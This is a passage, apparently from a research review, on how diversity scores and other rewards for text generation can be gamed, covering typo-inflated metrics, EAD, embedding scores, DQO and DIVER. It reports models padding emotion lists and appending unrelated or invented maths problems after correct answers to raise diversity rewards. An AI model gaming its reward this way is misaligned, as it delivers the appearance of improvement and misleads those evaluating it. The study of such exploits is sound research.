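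They tried three penalties for listing more emotions than the human labels do. If the correct answer has two emotions and the model lists six, the penalties multiply its reward by 0.20, 0.33 or 0.39. The third is meant to be the mildest, but it divides the logarithm of the number of emotions in the correct answer by the logarithm of the number the model lists. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, a model that lists two emotions when the correct answer has one gets no reward.

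All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score only slightly. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, compared with 62.84 for a model that had seen the same data without reinforcement learning. So at least 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning remained when the model could no longer pad its answers. This exploit contributed far less to the final score than the captioners' endings had.

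Overlisting may still have affected other tasks. The reinforced model was slightly worse than its predecessor at judging only whether a person sounded positive or negative, scoring 79.39 against 81.30 on one test. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to add more specific emotion terms where a simple label would do.

A related paper by Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AffectGPT-R1*, describes the same exploit and uses the same penalties. It also removes the penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty was holding back performance. Removing it makes sense if the worst known exploit is easy to describe. A rule about list length targets the padding directly, whereas a drift penalty discourages every change, including the improvements that training is meant to produce. But a specific rule offers no protection against exploits the researchers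 haven't noticed.

### When training on a score improves the text

Still, training on an imperfect score often makes text better. Liu and colleagues asked people to rate captions for 492 pictures, with three raters for each caption. Only 38% of the captions from ordinary training were rated at least acceptable. Both captioners trained on combinations of scores did significantly better, though neither came near the 87% for captions written by people. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) likewise found that, of the standard scores, CIDEr improved human ratings most when used as the reward.

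How accurate a captioner is at the start helps explain these results. One that gets most pictures wrong can raise its score by naming the right objects, which readers also want. As it improves, such gains become harder to find, and padding becomes a relatively easier way to raise the score. The same reward can therefore be useful early in training and harmful later, which matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

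It also helps to train on something that covers the qualities the score ignores. In the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, the model trained on both human summaries and the reward beat the model trained only on human summaries, both on ROUGE and on the two human ratings. Training on the summaries enabled it to write sentences, and the reward improved its choice of content. Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding CIDEr, which is sensitive to wording, to SPICE. People preferred the resulting captions to those from a model trained on a mix of older scores, even though that model did better on all of those older scores.

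Developers can also limit what the reward can change. The summariser in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to select sentences from the article, and a separate network then rewrote them. The reward could influence the summary's content but had little direct control over its grammar. Human raters, three for each of 100 articles, ranked its summaries above those of an earlier system for both relevance and readability.

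A fall in other scores can be an early warning that a gain in one score is not real. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, training on CIDEr raised that score from 90.9 to 106.3 and also improved the three other scores tested. Training on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered the other three, with CIDEr falling to 80.5. A rise in every score is less reliable evidence that a gain is real, because the same padding can raise several scores that count similar things. In the study by Guo and colleagues, removing the meaningless endings lowered all four reported scores.

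Liu and colleagues propose two requirements for a score used as a reward: text that people consider good should score high, and text that scores high should be good. Comparisons of existing systems usually test the first more thoroughly than the second, because few of those systems were designed to reach an extreme score. Distinct-1 failed the first requirement in Niu and Bansal's human study and the second in the 2015 comparison by Li and colleagues.

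## 2020 to 2026: testing and repairing the diversity scores

Since 2020, researchers have tested diversity scores more systematically and proposed many replacements. Most of these researchers wanted to remove a bias towards short texts or to measure differences in meaning, and few were trying to address misspellings. A score that achieves either goal may still reward a chatbot for misspelling "install" as "insatll".

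### Testing a score against a known amount of variety

Checking whether a score measures diversity requires texts of known diversity. Tevet and Berant (2020) obtained such texts in two ways in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*.

In the decoding test, language models generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Tevet and Berant calculated the rank correlation between the temperature and each diversity score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with the temperature and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

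In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but the rephrased responses all have the same meaning. A good score should distinguish the two kinds of set. Each task had 100 sets of each kind. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. The table gives the correlations.

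| Task | Temperature: distinct-n | Temperature: people | Content: distinct-n | Content: Sentence-BERT | Content: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuations of three words | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n, here averaged over sequences of one to five words, follows the temperature more closely than people's ratings do. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content. Raising it also damages the text. For a story about a fire next door, four of the five sample endings at a temperature of 0.25 were "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." A score that closely follows temperature tends to be higher for malformed endings like this one.

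People judged diversity of content better than every automatic score did. The sets come in only two kinds, so even a score that separated them perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.87, and the 0.85 for story endings is close to that maximum. Sentence-BERT, which compares embeddings, came close to people on the Reddit replies. Distinct-n did much worse on all three tasks.

Neither test includes deliberate misspellings. In pilot experiments, people gave badly written sets low diversity ratings even when the sets were varied, so Tevet and Berant told the raters to ignore quality. This makes the ratings a purer measure of variety, but raters who follow the instruction have no reason to mark down a typo.

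### Correcting for length

*Expectation-Adjusted Distinct*, or EAD, is a repair of distinct-1 proposed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. It addresses the bias against long texts by dividing the number of different words by the number one would expect from a random draw. Suppose a program draws *C* words from a vocabulary of *V* words, all equally likely. The chance that it never draws a particular word is $((V-1)/V)^C$, so a text of *C* words with *N* different ones scores

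$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C\right]}$$

The paper sets *V* to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. The table applies the formula to an invented sample of chatbot replies. In the second row, 100 words are misspelled in 100 new ways, but all the correct spellings still occur elsewhere in the sample. The third row assumes Heaps' law with β = 0.5.

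| Sample | Words | Different words | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.117 |
| 100 words misspelled | 10,000 | 1,100 | 0.110 | 0.129 |
| Four times as long | 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The misspellings raise both scores by 10%. EAD changes only the denominator, which depends on text length and vocabulary size, so a typo still counts as a new word.

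In a long sample, each typo raises EAD more than it raises distinct-1. One additional different word adds 1/*C* to distinct-1 but at least 1/*V* to EAD, which is about 33 times as much in a sample of a million words. A good new word has the same effect, but a model trained to raise EAD would keep gaining from typos however large the sample became.

EAD also corrects only partly for length in this example, falling by 23% as the sample grows. It would stay constant over this range only if β were about 0.69. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* reports stable values on large collections such as film subtitles but a decline on Twitter, and advises checking the score on the training data first.

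The paper also compared both scores with human ratings of ten chatbots. EAD raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations and from 0.62 to 0.65 on subtitles. But the raters' instructions used strings of letters to explain variety, with "a d e v s" and "g e d h e" making a more diverse set than "a b c d e" and "e d c a b" because they contain more unique "words". Although the instructions also told raters to use common sense instead of counting, those who had learned from this example might well have treated a misspelling as variety.

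A pooled ratio such as distinct-n falls as a set of texts grows, which distorts comparisons between sets of different sizes. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) had 50 machine answers per prompt but only about three human ones, so it compares answers in pairs. For each pair, it divides the number of four-character sequences that both answers contain by the number that occur in either.

This method gives typos partial diversity credit. If spaces count as characters, "install the driver" and "instal the driver" share 12 of 17 sequences, a similarity of 0.71. The similarity falls to 0.50 for "insatll the driver" and 0.38 for "remove the driver", the opposite instruction. Swapping two letters earns about four-fifths as much diversity credit as reversing the meaning.

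### Why shuffled words look varied

Self-BLEU counts the word sequences that texts share, usually up to four words long, and random texts share almost none. If a program picks each word at random from a list of 10,000, the chance that two particular four-word sequences match is one in 10 quadrillion. BLEU multiplies its results for each sequence length, so unless the software adds a small correction, the whole score is zero when no four-word sequence matches, and zero is the best possible self-BLEU score.

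In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) argue that a reliable score must not treat shuffled or nonsensical sentences as diverse. They tested 12 scores on a task in which a language model gets a few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and writes a set of four sensible sentences that each use all the words. They then made worse versions of these sets. In some, they replaced two of the four sentences with paraphrases of a third. In others, they shuffled all the words within each sentence or used grammatical sentences that made no sense. The table gives average scores for sets written by GPT-4-turbo, with self-BLEU reversed so that higher always means more diverse.

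| Score | Ordinary sentences | Mostly paraphrases | Shuffled words | Nonsensical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-4, reversed | 87.63 | 71.88 | 99.05 | 89.79 |
| Distinct-4 | 93.04 | 89.90 | 99.94 | 90.26 |
| Average embedding distance | 26.81 | 17.50 | 27.57 | 42.02 |
| Distance to the nearest other sentence | 20.09 | 9.54 | 21.34 | 35.18 |

Shuffling words gives text almost perfect scores on self-BLEU-4 and distinct-4. It would not change distinct-1, which ignores word order. The two embedding scores in the last rows hardly respond to shuffling, but they rise by 57% and 75% on grammatical nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random sentences look diverse because they seem to cover different topics. If so, the embedding scores are measuring real differences in meaning between useless sentences. Replacing self-BLEU with one of these scores as a reward would remove the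 incentive to scramble words but create an incentive to write grammatical nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend embedding scores. They asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, with instructions not to count nonsense as diversity, and measured how often each score gave the same answer. On the low-quality sets from GPT-4-turbo, the nearest-sentence score matched GPT-4o 80.8% of the time. Self-BLEU on sequences of up to three words matched it only 27.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. But both sets in a pair always had the same general level of quality, so the comparison didn't test whether a score ranks sensible sentences above nonsense. The averages in the table suggest that many scores would not. People checked GPT-4o's judgements on only 70 pairs, all high-quality.

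### When the text is too random

More random sampling can inflate a vocabulary measure without any training. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated texts from 2,000 prompts with the small language model Llama-3.2-3B at several temperatures, the setting that controls randomness. One of their measures, MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before the ratio of different words to all words drops below 0.72. The table compares MTLD with perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly.

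| Text | MTLD | Words used only once, in percent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 94.6 | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 38.9 | 612.5 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,081 | 35.2 | 7,049 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 32.5 | 14,476 |

At a temperature of 1.3, MTLD is 15,265, about 160 times the human value. The texts averaged only 443 tokens, so this figure must be extrapolated or counted across more than one text. Dubois and colleagues describe the output at high temperatures as nonsensical.

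They treat human text as the target rather than assuming that higher scores are better. By that standard, an MTLD of 15,265 is a clear warning. A reward based on this idea would stop increasing once a model reached the human level, much like the penalty that Li, Roller and colleagues used in 2019. But a model below that level could reach it with typos as easily as with good words. Matching people on one measure is also weak evidence that a model writes like them. At a temperature of 1.2, the percentage of words used only once is almost the same as in human writing, although MTLD is 75 times as high.

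Diversity measures can move in opposite directions on the same text. In the self-training experiment in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, one entropy measure, based only on the number of different tokens, fell by 0.81 bits, or about 43% fewer different tokens. Another, based on the chance that two randomly chosen tokens are the same, rose by 0.94 bits, meaning that this chance roughly halved. Both changes appeared in all five runs. A one-off typo counts as much as any other distinct token in the first measure, but it changes the second only slightly, mostly by making a common word a little less common.

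### Scores based on meaning

Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, proposed a score that ignores small differences in wording. It converts the replies in a chatbot's training data into embeddings and sorts them into 20 groups of similar replies. It then assigns each of the chatbot's own replies to the closest group and calculates

$$\text{Sem-Ent} = -\sum_{j=1}^{20} p_j \log p_j$$

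where $p_j$ is the share of replies in group *j*. The score is 0 if every reply falls in one group and reaches its maximum, about 3.0 with natural logarithms, if the replies are spread evenly over all 20. A reply such as "I dont knwo" would probably join the same group as "I don't know" and add nothing.

Han and colleagues compared the score with people's judgements of eight combinations of chatbot and decoding method. Its correlation with human ratings of diversity was 0.81, compared with 0.35 for distinct-3. A score that counts low-frequency words had a correlation of −0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems. Entropy over three-word sequences reached 0.70, and its difference from 0.81 could also be due to chance.

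With only twenty groups, "Tell me", "You're welcome" and "Bye" all fall into the same one, so a chatbot gets no credit for using all three. The examples printed from two of the most frequent groups are all short, while most of those from two rare groups are long, so a chatbot might improve its score partly by changing the length of its replies. Since every reply must go into some group, gibberish could raise the score if it landed in the less common ones.

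Han and colleagues also used the groups in training, giving human replies from large groups less weight and penalising the chatbot for producing replies from the most frequent groups. Unlike the inverse token frequency loss of 2018, this method does not give a stock reply extra weight for containing a rare misspelling, as long as the misspelling does not move the reply to another group. Raters found the resulting replies more appropriate and informative than those of the comparison methods, and the older word-based scores rose too.

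An average of embedding distances, computed without grouping the texts, does not capture differences in form if the embeddings represent only meaning. Five rephrasings of one idea would probably get a low score, even if a reader would enjoy the varied wording. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that embeddings can also represent style. Sloppy spelling might raise a score based on such embeddings because it would count as a different style.

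Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and Wikipedia texts. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread over them and how far apart the topics were. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives, and Graph Entropy did best overall. Their benchmark tests whether a measure detects these changes in topic, so it does not show which would best resist malformed text.

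Embedding scores can also be biased by text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words and to its first 150 words. With DeBERTa embeddings, the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. If diversity is one minus similarity, the short versions score three times as high, though both come from the same comments. BGE embeddings had a similar bias, while mpnet embeddings had almost none.

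Liu had concluded in an earlier study that conservative commenters on Reddit began to write more alike after late 2022. To test this, Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and recalculated the difference between conservatives and liberals. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference. The average length of comments in the conservative group had fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off, and the similarity score had largely changed with length.

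To correct for length, they group comments of similar length, compute similarity within each group, and average the results. They warn against a more common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the remainder, because it can reverse a real effect.

For someone training a chatbot, this means that an embedding score and distinct-1 may both rise merely because replies get shorter.

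### Counting only real words

Another repair withholds credit from any word that is not in a dictionary. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, used it to evaluate text in six Southeast Asian languages. They wanted to exclude words from other languages, into which models tend to drift, but the rule excludes most misspellings as well. Their score is

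$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5} \frac{\text{different } n\text{-word sequences made only of dictionary words}}{\text{all } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

The three replies about a driver show the effect. They are only three words long, so the average here stops at three-word sequences.

| Replies | Ordinary distinct-n, averaged | Dictionary words only |
|---|---|---|
| "install the driver" three times | 0.33 | 0.33 |
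| The same, with two misspelled | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| "install", "update" and "remove the driver" | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The two misspelled replies now score zero, and the replies with different instructions keep their full score. Replacing a dictionary word with a non-word cannot raise this score, because it adds no valid sequence and may remove some. Adding junk at the end lowers the score because the junk still counts in the denominator.

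The rule checks spelling but not whether the sentence makes sense, so an error that produces another dictionary word, such as "form" for "from", still counts. Any list of random dictionary words also counts, and would get a nearly perfect score if it were short enough to avoid repetition.

Sinanta and colleagues prompted existing language models instead of training one to raise the score. Their prompt included 300 words from the dictionary and a few human-written examples, and they compared its output with that of a prompt that named only a topic. Two native speakers per language rated fluency from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for paragraphs in three of the languages.

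| Language | Diversity, topic only | Diversity, with dictionary | Fluency, topic only | Fluency, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.546 | 0.721 | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 0.508 | 0.712 | 4.72 | 3.54 |
| Hitu | 0.013 | 0.509 | 1.61 | 2.83 |

The extra diversity did not reduce fluency in Indonesian, but a similar gain in Vietnamese came with a drop in fluency of more than a point. The Vietnamese text used real words but sounded unnatural. Annotators reported that the Vietnamese dictionary included valid words that people seldom use and lacked some familiar ones.

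The diversity figures somewhat favour the dictionary prompt, because the score counts words from the same dictionary that supplied the prompt. For Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia, that dictionary has only 1,347 words, and a model would get no credit for a correct word missing from it. A support chatbot scored this way would likewise get no credit for a command name such as "fdisk" if the dictionary lacked it.

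*Learning from Context* (2026) uses a simpler version for a model that writes letter by letter. It counts the different words of at least five or six letters that also occur in a fixed test text, and separately reports what share of all such words are valid. The minimum length excludes short words, which random letters often form by chance. However, any misspelling in the test text counts as valid, because the word list comes from that text rather than a curated dictionary.

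Correctly spelled text can also vary in trivial ways. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) studies maths problems and feedback on essays, where a model can make two outputs look different by changing a name or a number. The study replaces names, numbers and quotations with general labels and measures diversity with and without this masking. A similar step could replace every misspelling with one label. The three driver replies with two misspellings would then contain four different words instead of five, and distinct-1 would fall from 0.56 to 0.44. Correcting the spelling instead would bring it back to 0.33.

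### Counting variety only among acceptable outputs

A dictionary can reject a malformed word but not a nonsensical sentence made of good words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity should not be evaluated without considering quality, and they suggest developing a score that combines the two. In its simplest form, such a score would discard the unacceptable outputs and count the different meanings among the rest:

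$$\frac{\text{number of different meanings among acceptable outputs}}{\text{number of all outputs}}$$

The choice of denominator can change which chatbot scores higher. Suppose a chatbot writes nine replies of gibberish and one good reply. Dividing the number of different meanings among its acceptable replies by the number of acceptable replies gives it a perfect 1/1, whereas dividing by all ten replies gives 0.1. Another chatbot that writes ten acceptable replies with four different meanings gets 0.4 either way, so it ranks above the first only when the denominator includes all replies.

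A diversity score needs checks for both quality and differences in meaning. Most readers would understand "insatll the driver" and might accept it as an answer, so it could pass a quality threshold, and a score that compared strings would count it as new. A score that compared meanings would group it with "install the driver". But without a quality threshold, comparing meanings would give credit for the absurd sentences that raised the embedding scores in 2025.

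The table compares the main scores. None of the studies of meaning-based scores deliberately inserted misspellings, so those entries are inferences from how the scores work.

| Score | What it counts | Do typos raise it? | What else can raise it without better text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Different word sequences as a share of all sequences | Yes | Shorter texts; shuffled words if *n* is above 1 |
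| EAD | Different words relative to a random draw | Yes | Any other junk strings |
| Self-BLEU, reversed | Word sequences not shared with other outputs | Yes | Shuffled or random words |
| Pairwise character overlap, reversed | Four-character sequences that two outputs do not share | Yes, but small slips earn less | Trivial rewording |
| Entropy | How evenly the text uses different words | Yes, especially typos in common words | Very high temperature |
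| MTLD | How long a text runs before words repeat too often | Yes | Very high temperature |
| Sem-Ent | Spread of replies over 20 groups | Probably not, unless the reply changes group | Gibberish that lands in rare groups |
| Average embedding distance | Differences between embeddings | Probably a little | Nonsensical sentences; shorter texts with some embedding models |
| Distinct-n with a dictionary | Different sequences made only of listed words | Only if the typo is itself a listed word | Odd or random choices of listed words |
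| Different meanings among acceptable outputs | Meanings that pass a quality check | No, if the comparison of meanings is accurate | Mistakes in judging quality or meaning |

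## 2025 and 2026: language models rewarded for diversity

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained large language models on diversity rewards, much as Niu and Bansal had done with small chatbots in 2020. Large models rarely answer "I don't know", but they tend to give many users nearly the same answer. Most of the new rewards compare meanings instead of counting words, so a misspelling should add little to the reward. During training, some models raised their rewards in other ways, such as adding an unrelated problem after a correct answer.

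### Lighthouses and rare phrases

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models, using five prompts, and found that 88.3% contained words from a list of only 11, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and words for lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. The four models differed little. The 11 words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they do occur in preference data, which records the answers people liked better. All current models have probably learned from the same preference data.

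Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories that people had written for the same Reddit prompts. The machine stories were more alike than the human ones, according to both human raters and three automatic methods. Raising the temperature or telling a model what to avoid made no meaningful difference to this similarity, which is one reason to try changing the training.

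A score that rewards rare phrases could rate a leading language model as more varied than a human writer, even if the model keeps writing about the same thing, such as a lighthouse. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) translated machine-written text into another language and back to get a paraphrase, then compared the two versions. In nearly all the leading models, the original had more word pairs that do not occur in ordinary text than the paraphrase did. Most of these models also used more rare word sequences than people do. The effect was small or absent in Meta's Llama models.

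A model can also use too few rare words and produce too many malformed ones. *GRAFT* (2026) examined diffusion language models that had not been rewarded for diversity. Such models refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it token by token. The models used common words about as often as people do and rare words less often, but they produced non-words at about twice the human rate. When they summarised articles, 3.53% of their output was invented proper nouns found in neither the article nor a dictionary, compared with 0.82% in human summaries. The entropy of their word use still looked normal, because common words dominate that score.

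### Entropy bonuses and unlikely answers

One way to reward diversity is to add a bonus for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the bonus favours spreading probability widely, whether or not the extra tokens make sense.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten good ways to continue a sentence and gives each a probability of 10%. The entropy is 2.30, using natural logarithms. Adding an eleventh good continuation and sharing the probability equally raises the entropy by 0.10. Spreading 1% of the probability evenly over the other 99,990 tokens, nearly all of which make no sense there, instead raises it by 0.15. If this happened at every position, about 63% of 100-token replies would contain at least one such token. The quality reward counteracts this, so the outcome depends on how large the bonus is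 and how reliably the quality reward penalizes such tokens.

In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested an entropy bonus on two small models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. One followed everyday instructions from the Dolly collection, and the other solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On Dolly, the entropy bonus gave a distinct-1 of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for training on quality alone. But the average quality score from a reward model fell from 5.65 to 4.71, and even the score for the best of ten replies fell from 8.39 to 7.70.

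On the mathematics problems, the same method did not reduce accuracy, which was 77.0% with the bonus and 76.8% without it. The chance that at least one of ten answers was correct rose from 87.9% to 92.6%. The method was designed to apply its bonus to correct answers, which may explain why it worked better on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the poorer Dolly replies contained meaningless tokens, so the cause of the lower quality is unclear from their results.

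They also tested a method that favours answers to which the model gave a low probability. On the mathematics problems, it raised distinct-1 from 0.09 to 0.26, but the chance of a correct answer in ten attempts fell from 87.9% to 80.4%. As Yoshida found with single words, a low probability can be a sign of either originality or error.

### Diversity as a volume

Chen and colleagues proposed a reward based on meaning, called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). For each prompt, the model writes several responses, usually four. Each response's embedding can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, and the arrows for responses with similar meanings point in similar directions.

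The program then fills in a table, the similarity matrix *L*, with the similarity of every pair of responses. A response has a similarity of 1 with itself and about 0 with an unrelated one. The diversity score is the determinant of this matrix. For two responses with similarity *s*, it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

This is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span. If the responses mean the same thing, the arrows lie on top of each other and the area is zero. If they are unrelated, the arrows are at right angles and the area is 1. With more responses, the determinant is the square of a volume.

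A volume can detect duplicates that an average distance misses. For example, if four responses form two identical pairs that are unrelated to each other, four of the six pairwise distances are 1 and two are 0, so the average is 0.67. Four different responses that each have a similarity of 0.5 with the others have a lower average distance, 0.5. The determinant of the similarity matrix ranks the different responses higher, at 0.31 compared with 0 for the duplicated pairs.

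A test with travel advice shows the same weakness of average distance. Chen and colleagues asked each trained model 100 times to recommend a city. The model trained only on quality named Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with average distance named four cities, and 85 of its answers were New Orleans or Asheville. The model trained with the determinant named 11 cities, although 86 of its answers were Budapest, Chiang Mai or New Orleans.

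To combine diversity with quality, DQO trains the model to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log \det(L) - \beta D$$

Here *r* is the quality reward for response $y_i$ to prompt *x*, *k* is the number of responses, and α sets the weight of diversity. *D* is the usual measure of drift from the original model, and β sets the penalty for it. Each response can be pictured as an arrow, with quality as its length and meaning as its direction. The volume is largest when the arrows are long and point in different directions, so good, varied responses score best. But a large difference in meaning can also make up for low quality.

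### The identity term

When two responses are almost identical, the determinant is close to zero and its logarithm is a huge negative number, which can outweigh the quality reward and make training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore use log det(*L* + *I*), where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The identity term also reduces the reward for irrelevant responses. Suppose the model has written two good replies with a similarity of 0.9 and could replace one of them with something unrelated. With α = 1 and no identity term, the replacement raises the diversity part of the objective by 1.66. The quality reward is scaled during training to a maximum of about 1, so the model would gain more from the irrelevant reply than it could from a perfect one. With the identity term, the increase in the diversity part is only 0.23.

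Each response gets a bonus for what it adds to the group, found by comparing the determinant with and without that response. The next table gives this bonus, calculated from the formula, for a group of four identical responses and a group of four unrelated ones. The last three columns show Chen and colleagues' results on Dolly for different weights on the identity matrix.

| Identity weight | Bonus if all identical | Bonus if all unrelated | Distinct-1 | Distinct-4 | Quality |
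|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.02 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 makes the gap between the two bonuses four and a half times as large. At 0.1, distinct-1 doubled and the quality score fell by almost half. At 0.5, distinct-1 rose by about a third and quality improved slightly. That improvement may mean nothing, because the paper gives the quality score at a weight of 1 as 6.56 in one place and 5.92 in another.

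A moderate push for diversity did no harm, but a stronger one did a lot, a pattern that resembles Goodhart's law. Distinct-1 was not the reward, and it did not reveal the decline because it kept rising as the replies got worse. The paper does not describe the replies that produced the score of 3.44.

Halving α to 0.5 weakened the effect, giving a distinct-1 of 0.34 and a quality score of 6.04 at an identity weight of 0.1. On the mathematics problems, the most extreme setting raised distinct-1 from 0.13 to 0.38 and cut accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%, so someone looking only at that figure would have missed most of the damage.

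### Unrelated problems after the answer

Developers often train models on mathematics with an outcome reward, which checks only whether the final answer is correct. When Chen and colleagues combined this reward with their diversity reward, the model learned to answer the question and then add random or irrelevant material.

In one example, the question is how many coins Gretchen has if she has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones. The response reaches the correct total, 110, then continues with an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The correct answer had already earned the outcome reward, and the extra question moved the response's embedding away from those of the other responses.

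Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that adding an unrelated problem would lower the reward. The model instead began to add material that looked related. Asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it correctly answered five, then made up and solved another problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog.

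Here the model exploits the metric with whole paragraphs instead of single words. All the words in the two printed examples are spelled correctly, so a spell-checker or a dictionary-based score would not flag them. The relevance check failed for much the same reason as the original reward. It measured a resemblance that the model could produce without being useful.

The successful remedy was to replace the outcome reward with a reward model that scores the whole response. Chen and colleagues report that the exploit then disappeared, because the extra material now lowered the quality score more than it raised the diversity score. They do not count how often the model added material before or after the change. They note that needing a reward model limits the method's use on many reasoning tasks, where outcome rewards are common.

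The weight given to a reward model in training limits how well it can protect quality. The Dolly experiments used a reward model throughout, but quality still collapsed when the identity weight fell to 0.1.

### A bonus for correct answers only

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the outcome reward and restricted the diversity bonus instead. Their method, DIVER, trains models on competition mathematics. They wanted varied attempts because a model that tries several approaches is more likely to solve a hard problem.

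They used two diversity scores. The first averages 1 minus BLEU over the other responses to the same problem, so it rewards wording that the others do not share. The second is the share of formulas in a response that appear in none of the others. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and the reward for a response is

$$r' = r + \lambda \cdot \min(d, \sigma) \quad \text{if the answer is correct, and } r' = r \text{ if it is not}$$

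*r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *d* is the diversity score, and σ is the cap on *d*. The weight λ shrinks during training, so the model explores early and focuses on accuracy later.

To test the restriction, Hu and colleagues also trained models with the bonus for all responses and with the bonus for wrong answers only. In both cases, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. The paper directly compares training with and without the restriction, but it presents the results as curves and does not count particular exploits.

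Giving a diversity bonus to all responses, including wrong ones, is especially risky on hard problems because of how the training method scales rewards. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the diversity bonus. Dividing by the spread magnifies even tiny differences, so the model learns to write unusual wrong answers.

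The same arithmetic limits the effect of the shrinking weight, λ. If all eight answers are correct, dividing by the spread cancels λ, so the push for diversity on that problem stays just as strong until λ reaches zero. The cap still helps because all responses above it get the same bonus.

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that their bonus leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, whatever the value of λ. This is hard to reconcile with their formula. If the bonus is not restricted to correct answers, the reward for a finished response is its correctness plus a multiple of its diversity, so with a large enough λ an unusual wrong answer scores higher than a plain correct one. In their experiments, the outcome depended on the restriction to correct answers.

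DIVER's condition would not rule out the exploit with Gretchen's coins, because that response was correct. If a solution contains four formulas and all of them appear in the other responses, it scores 0. Adding an unrelated problem with four new formulas raises the score to 4/8, or 0.5. A misspelling can also raise the score based on BLEU, because it breaks up word sequences that the response would otherwise share with the others.

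Some indirect evidence suggests that this did not happen much. Padding should have made DIVER's solutions less relevant and efficient, but another language model ranked them first in 76.4% of cases on criteria that included both qualities. The version that used both diversity scores averaged 43.1 on six mathematics tests, against 40.7 for a common alternative that makes it easier for training to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. The alternative kept its responses varied, but its entropy rose late in training to a level that Hu and colleagues considered a problem.

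### Quality gates

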